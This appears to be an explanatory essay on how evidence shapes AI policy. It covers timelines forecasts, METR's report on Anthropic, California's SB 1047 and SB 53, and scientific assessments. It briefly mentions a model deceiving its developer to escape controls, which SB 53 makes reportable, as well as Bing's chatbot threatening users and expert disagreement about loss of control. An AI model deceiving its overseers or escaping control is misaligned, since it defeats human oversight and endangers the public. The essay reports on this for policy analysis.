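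The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, models how AI might speed up its own development. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In August 2026 the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

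The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. AI would reach this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

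The two groups were forecasting slightly different things, but their definitions cannot explain most of the gap. The institute's median expert gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, if it arrives at all. The chance that it arrives this century is 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project gives a comparable achievement at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving more than a decade before then. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the institute's panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

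A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even some people who expect rapid progress dispute the AI Futures Project's forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

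Recent events have surprised both groups. In April 2026 the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour tasks on METR's tests with 80 per cent reliability, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Lifland and colleagues report that even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report.

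Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated what novices could do with its help. Before the results of the biology trial were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Officials therefore cannot correct such forecasts simply by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

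Forecasts have reached politicians. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the forecast *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on *The Guardian*'s reporting. The AI Futures Project also testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But this attention did not lead to agreement. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

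### Whether a probability of catastrophe counts as evidence

Many experts have also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, a figure often called "p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They say that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can explain where these probabilities come from.

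They consider three possible sources for an estimate of the risk. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, known as a reference class, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of smaller impacts to extrapolate from, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. The third source is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent, even after months of trying to persuade each other. The official in the earlier example, whose threshold for action was 2.5 per cent, would adopt her rule if she believed the AI experts and reject it if she believed the superforecasters.

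A good track record might show whom to believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot do so for rare events. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. Call this floor ε. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a share ε of events. On those events a standard measure of accuracy, the logarithmic score, differs by an amount of order ε, so the overall difference is of order ε². The chance variation in the average score over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). To see the difference through that variation, an evaluator would need on the order of:

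N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

This figure assumes that the two people forecast different events, drawn from the full range of probabilities. A test aimed at rare events needs far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were correct, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). Evaluators can therefore detect overestimates of rare events if they have enough similar cases. But they cannot check whether skill at predicting bank failures, for example, carries over to human extinction, so the argument about reference classes is stronger than the one about scoring.

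In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal supports that argument, pointing out that a trend in deaths caused by current AI would be weak evidence about the future systems people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They accept forecasts of measurable milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. The recent surprises show that such forecasts can also be badly wrong, but everyone could see the error within a few years.

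Defenders of probabilities reply that vague words are no better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers let people track who makes accurate predictions, and can complement scenario planning. An official who calls a risk "remote", as the Southwood working party did with BSE, is also estimating a probability, but one that nobody can check. But numbers can also be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

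A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. They answer part of this objection in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a choice of evidentiary standard, and someone who fears a catastrophe more than a needless restriction could choose the opposite standard without disputing any of their evidence.

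Another reader pointed out that the threshold formula needs the probability of harm if the government does nothing, whereas a forecaster's p(doom) usually includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. A low p(doom) could mean that AI is safe, or that the forecaster expects strict regulation. Forecasters could avoid this confusion by giving one estimate with a particular rule in place and another without it.

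Officials can also use a wide range of estimates without choosing one, by calculating how high the risk must be to justify a policy and then seeing which forecasters' estimates fall above or below that threshold. A cheap policy, such as requiring developers to report accidents, may be justified at 0.38 per cent as well as at 3 per cent, while a halt to AI development may not be. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk, and recommends that policymakers also use ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require a probability.

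### What developers choose to publish

On 5 November 2026, METR published the report on Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main findings. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but described this estimate as very uncertain.

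Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material included the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. This is selective disclosure, in which the party that holds the evidence decides what others may see. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's published conclusions.

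Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason does not apply in the tobacco case, because publishing the companies' files would not have made cigarettes deadlier. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but outsiders cannot judge whether the cuts were necessary or just convenient without seeing what Anthropic removed.

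It is also unclear which way the company's financial interest would bias its evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also persuade a government to intervene. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models.

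Developers also control what outsiders know by deciding when to release a model. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for an earlier model. METR's comparable figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still make a case that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

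Selective disclosure can also make evidence look more independent than it is. An official might hear in the same week that METR had found a speed-up, that Anthropic's co-founder agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and that the AI Futures Project now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. All three could be wrong if Anthropic's data were misleading, because METR relied on that data and Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast.

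Outsiders can check confidential evidence without publishing it, as the team that re-examined the Harvard Six Cities data did. METR did something similar at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation and subject to its redactions. A government could send in a second team with a legal right to see the same data, and let it report to officials without the developer's approval.

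## The dispute over how much proof an AI law needs

Legislators must pass a law to create a legal right to inspect a developer's data, and they disagree about how much evidence of danger they need first. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk and said that any state approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Exactly a year later he signed a bill by the same state senator about the same danger, which left out some of the duties in the first bill.

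### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the first bill, SB 1047. The version the California Legislature passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

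Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the full audit report.

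This standard fell between the two that gave opposite answers in the solvent example. It required the developer to take reasonable care, the usual test in American negligence cases. The state did not have to show that a model had hurt anyone, and the developer did not have to prove its model safe. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that nobody would have had to prove anything or prevent every harm.

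### The objections and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, but ample evidence of harm from discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill, because there were no standard tests a developer could use to check whether its model might cause critical harm.

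Lofgren supported her first point with a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on models that anyone can download. The paper found too little research to judge how much risk such models add, which is not the same as finding that the risk is low. Her point about testing was stronger, because a law that relies on tests nobody knows how to run prevents little harm even if the danger is real.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that national security experts considered the risks serious and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological and chemical weapons as a potential threat from their models. He added that the companies had already promised to do the testing and that a federal standards agency had published draft guidance. He argued that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never legislate. Most of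 his evidence was expert opinion, which ranks near the bottom of the usual hierarchy of evidence. But some of it came from companies with a financial reason to downplay the danger, which makes it more credible than ordinary opinion.

Eight members of Congress from California then wrote to Newsom, warning that the bill would put the state's economy at risk with "very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists their opposition as one of the things that helped defeat the bill.

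In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what such an analysis would contain or what result would have persuaded him to sign. In a statement from California Senate District 11, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis.

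### A wider definition of evidence

Newsom asked a group of academics for the analysis. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom named Li when he announced the veto. She had already opposed SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce, quoted her warning that the bill's restrictions on openly shared models would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

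Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, accepted more kinds of evidence than Lofgren had. Besides observed harm, it counted simulations, tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. It noted that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. By this standard, California could have grounds to act even if AI had not yet caused mass casualties.

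The group used the early internet to argue that choices made at the start of a technology are hard to reverse. It concluded from tobacco and fossil fuels that companies may know about a danger long before the public does. It therefore recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside assessment and a system for reporting harmful events. Like other famous disasters, the tobacco and fossil fuel cases cannot show how often early warnings are correct.

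### What SB 53 kept

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to put these recommendations into law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and most of its duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

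| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish how the company assesses and limits the risk |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company must follow its own published plan |
| Test results | Keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Publish a summary |
| Outside audit | Every year | State how far outsiders were involved |
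| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

SB 53 replaced the proposed ban on releasing dangerous models with a duty to describe how the company handles the danger, and the proposed audit requirement with a duty to say whether an audit took place. The law still prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their own plans. But each company decides what its plan contains, and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

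An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes legislators made to earlier drafts of SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office.

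Newsom had asked for better evidence, but SB 1047, which he vetoed, would have produced more of it than SB 53, which he signed. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general read a developer's full safety protocol on request. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the state has no similar right to read it on request.

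The evidence of danger did not weaken between SB 1047 and SB 53. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. If evidence alone had decided the outcome, SB 53 should have been at least as strict as SB 1047. The committee's list suggests that industry opposition better explains why it was less strict.

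Newsom's main complaint in 2024 also applied to SB 53, the law he later signed. The law selects models by the same number of calculations, so it misses the small, specialised models he had worried about. He may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable for a duty to publish documents but not for a power to block a release. Several researchers had argued for a similar distinction in the meantime.

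### The argument over "evidence-based AI policy"

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers, including Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in 2024. They argued that legislators should adopt "highly committal" policies, meaning ones that are costly or hard to reverse, only when there is strong evidence of the risks those policies address. They proposed four projects: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each case, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to future conditions.

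Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that these goals were too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. They objected more fundamentally that existing evidence gives a biased picture of the risks, so a high standard of proof would lead governments to systematically neglect some of them. Developers disclose what suits them. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, such as a chatbot's openly racist statements, more than the subtler biases that remain after training has removed the open ones.

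Unprecedented risks are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes reassured people more than they should have. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight has about a 39 per cent chance of completing nine flights safely. A few years of AI use without a catastrophe is similarly weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, and weaker still if the next models can do things that earlier ones could not.

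Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

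They list 15 objectives for such rules. Measured against the duties in SB 53, the objectives divide roughly as follows:

| In SB 53 | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Mostly met | Internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; documented security measures; whistleblower protection; incident reports |
| Partly met | Basic information about each model; independent risk assessments; documents available to the public and, unredacted, to the authorities |
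| Not met | A government AI institute; registration of models; monitoring reports after release; records of computing use; documented shutdown procedures; comparison of companies' documents in court; labels on AI-generated content |

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union fully met nine of the objectives and the United States one.

By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani, Li and 18 others published an article in *Science* on how policy can speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explains that the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence", and acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The article recommends testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after release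 and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Most of these recommendations overlap with the 15 objectives.

They still differ over when to impose costly restrictions, and neither group specifies what evidence would justify them. The *Science* article mentions protocols that could settle this in advance by tying particular findings to particular policies. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. SB 53 contains no such protocol for the state. Developers choose their own danger thresholds and decide how to respond when a model crosses one.

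### Whether to wait for proof of marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a stricter test in December 2024. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". His firm invests in AI companies and had opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles".

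Marginal risk is the right quantity to estimate, because keeping instructions out of a chatbot prevents little harm if a criminal can find the same ones in a library. Some of the evidence in the California debate did not measure marginal risk. The Assembly committee's analysis, for example, describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Without a comparison group that had only a search engine, nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed.

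California's legislators did consider marginal risk. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and SB 53 has a similar exclusion. The legislators disagreed with Casado about who should have to measure the added risk, and whether to legislate before anyone had measured it.

Proof could take a long time to arrive. The randomised trial with laboratory novices could not rule out either no effect or a doubling, and the models it tested are already out of date. The baseline also rises if each new model is compared only with existing ones. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a dangerous project 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last. Each step might be too small to detect, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the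 internet without AI. This requires test data that mostly belong to developers, and Casado's rule would delay any new law requiring developers to supply them.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who made three statements calling for more evidence. One came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren and other members of Congress in 2024, and one from a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990. The statements sound alike, but this proves little because honest sceptics also ask for more evidence.

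The facts behind the statements were also very different. By 1965 researchers had counted smokers' deaths from lung cancer, so anyone who denied the tobacco evidence was rejecting a measured harm. Lofgren was declining to act on a predicted harm, since by 2024 nobody had died in a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI. She may have set the standard of proof too high, but she described the record of past harm accurately.

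Hiscott also makes the tobacco comparison in *Smokescreen* (2025), but notes that some leaders of AI companies openly warn about their own technology. One cynical explanation, she adds, is that the warnings may persuade regulators to rely on the companies for guidance. Even so, when a company publicly describes a danger, it is harder for others to claim that the danger is imaginary.

The restrictions on CFCs are a closer precedent, because governments acted on a prediction. But that prediction rested on laboratory chemistry, and nobody has an equally well-tested account of how an AI system would escape human control. Predictions of biological misuse have better support, because people know what a pathogen can do, and researchers can test how much a model helps someone make one.

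The tobacco comparison is most useful on the narrower question of who holds the information. Like the cigarette companies, AI developers know more about their own products than governments do. This is a good reason to require disclosure, even if the hidden information turns out to be reassuring.

### Whether a duty to report needs less proof

A reporting law prevents little harm directly, so its value depends on whether the information changes a later decision. In the earlier threshold example, the official who put the loss at 50 units was right to reject the restriction, but learning within a year whether the hazard was real was worth up to 2.6 units to her. She should therefore support a reporting law that would give her the answer if its burden is below 2.6 units. If the reports would reveal a real hazard only half the time, that limit falls to 1.3 units.

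This supports Casper and colleagues on the main point, that a duty to report can be worthwhile even when harm is too unlikely to justify a duty to stop. But reporting has no value if nobody reads the reports or if the legislature could not act on them. American cities did not adopt most of the nudges they tested, including many that worked, so a law that supplies evidence won't necessarily lead officials to act on it.

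Casper and colleagues call the downside of a process rule such as registration practically negligible, but they do not estimate the combined cost of all 15 objectives. They may also underestimate the risk of false reassurance. A company could publish a long safety plan that describes weak precautions, and a busy official might mistake its length for rigour. Opponents worry that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

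The distinction also shows that many objections to SB 1047 were too broad. The lack of observed harm was a serious argument against the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, which was a substantive rule. It was a much weaker argument against the requirements for audits, test records and incident reports, which were mostly process rules. Lofgren herself supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

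### The charge of undisclosed industry ties

Casper and colleagues also alleged that the 2024 article hid conflicts of interest. By their count, 5 of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the article listed only their university posts. One was a vice president for AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies, including Li's World Labs and the data firm Databricks.

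In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies, so readers still could not judge how each author might gain. The acknowledgements in the 2025 *Science* article do name companies connected with several authors, including World Labs and Databricks.

The charge of poor disclosure is sound, but it does not show that the argument was wrong or that company interests shaped it. Twelve of the authors were not on Casper and colleagues' list, and the reporting and testing the article favoured would burden AI companies. Avoiding all industry ties would be difficult. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

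Overlapping membership also makes it harder for officials to get independent advice. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led California's working group and helped write the *Science* article, which appeared about six weeks after the group's final report. Legislators should not have counted the report and the article as two independent opinions.

### How parties divide over proof and disclosure

The fight over SB 1047 was largely among Democrats, including Wiener, Lofgren and Newsom. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from outside California in late 2021 and early 2022, and found that the type of rule affected whether the parties split. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only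 about 2 per cent of the offices contacted took part, so these figures are rough.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four sets of AI rules became law. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. An opponent called bias in such software a "theoretical potential problem", and legislators disputed whether anyone could check for it. The sponsor then removed the requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Disclosure had also replaced proof as the demand in California.

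Disclosure rules can still divide the parties. In 2019 Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. In 2021 some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race, although it contained no means of enforcement. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that early agreement on mild rules can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees the rules as a first step and the other sees them as a way to prevent further regulation. They studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed cases in which the parties divided earlier.

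SB 53 may rest on a similar agreement. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, after passing an earlier version 37 to 0. Legislators who accepted the bill as a limit on regulation may resist stricter rules even if the evidence it produces supports them.

### What evidence the new laws will produce

California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, combining the reports and omitting companies' names. The summary will probably contain few near misses, because SB 53 makes most events reportable only if they have caused injury or other harm. If thieves copied a model and nobody was hurt, SB 1047 would have required a report, but SB 53 generally does not. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test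 designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The published safety plans will be more useful for comparison. Researchers can check whether two companies set different danger thresholds, and whether a company loosens its threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. Researchers cannot tell from the plans alone whether staff follow them. Employees may report violations to the attorney general, who must publish a yearly summary of these reports. However, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it does not cover contractors.

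New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them and publish annual reports. If officials in the two states were willing to share confidential reports, they could compare what a company first tells New York about an incident with what it tells California up to 12 days later.

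Two bills introduced in California in 2025 concerned the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, the state would designate private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits. This would produce outside assessments, but certifiers that depend on developers for business might compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would help officials judge an audit's credibility, but the bill would not itself require developers to be audited.

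The federal government may override state laws before they produce much evidence. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether the state laws survive depends on Congress, the courts and federal agencies.

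Supporters of a single national rule reasonably complain about cost, since a company could face 50 sets of forms. Newsom defended SB 53 partly on the ground that no comprehensive federal framework existed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A federal law with equivalent reporting duties could preserve most of the evidence and add access to classified information that states lack. If Congress barred the states from acting without imposing such duties itself, officials would again depend largely on what developers chose to tell them.

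## Scientific assessments of AI for governments

In the fight over SB 1047, Wiener and Lofgren each relied on experts and studies that the other found unconvincing. A scientific assessment aims to give officials a common account of the evidence before they argue about policy. Governments or an international body appoint experts to review existing research and report what it supports, usually without running new studies. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that managing AI's risks will require coordination among many actors with different interests, values and perceptions. Whether these actors accept an assessment depends heavily on who appoints the experts, who is allowed to change the text, how the experts report doubt and disagreement, and whether they may recommend policies.

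### How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

The usual model for these assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate most of the candidate authors, and elect the bureau of scientists that selects authors from the candidates. The authors write a report that can exceed a thousand pages and revise it after outside review. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

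Governments accept the long report as a whole but negotiate its short summary line by line. Delegates go through each sentence on a screen and move on once nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse any change that the long report does not support. A government can therefore weaken or delete a true statement more easily than insert a false one. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording about the human influence on climate, and delegates finally agreed to call it "discernible" instead of "appreciable".

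The IPCC uses fixed terms to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent, while a separate scale rates confidence by the amount of evidence and how consistent it is. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, however, readers took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. IPCC reports may describe what a policy would do, but they are not allowed to recommend one.

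### Whether approval makes findings more trusted or more cautious

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that a government cannot easily dismiss a text it has approved. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, although the United States declared that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" the report. Approval clearly did not commit these four to much. It may still have made the findings harder for other governments to ignore, but there is no identical, unapproved report to compare it with.

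There is better evidence that approval removes politically awkward material. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 report on reducing emissions, wrote that governments cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation. They also deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report kept these findings, which were sensitive because they could affect negotiations over who should cut emissions.

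Scientists can also be cautious without pressure from governments. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The summary disclosed the omission, but in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that such figures stick in policymakers' minds, as the word "remote" did with BSE. The next report, in 2013, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period.

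The IPCC's 2021 summary included the more extreme possibility, with the label "low confidence". It stated that sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved the summary line by line, including that statement, so their approval does not have to exclude severe and poorly understood risks. The IPCC can also err towards alarm. Its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, but the claim was in a chapter of the full report, which governments do not edit.

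### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives governments much less control. It grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and was commissioned by the British government. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each with contributions from about 100 experts. About 30 countries, together with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the chair and writers had the final say over the text. They covered only general-purpose AI and made no policy recommendations.

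The UK government said that the interim version highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The 2025 edition did the same for loss of control, reporting broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Officials can learn from this passage that experts dispute the risk, but not how many held each view.

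The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was published anyway. At the IPCC, where governments must approve the summaries, a single determined government can delay one for days. Governments don't have to approve the AI report, so they can't delay it this way, but they can also ignore it without having to account for an earlier approval.

The 2025 edition brought the term "evidence dilemma" into common use. It warned that measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. David Collingridge had described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that a technology is easiest to control when its harms are hardest to foresee. The 2025 edition described two partial remedies: deciding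 in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

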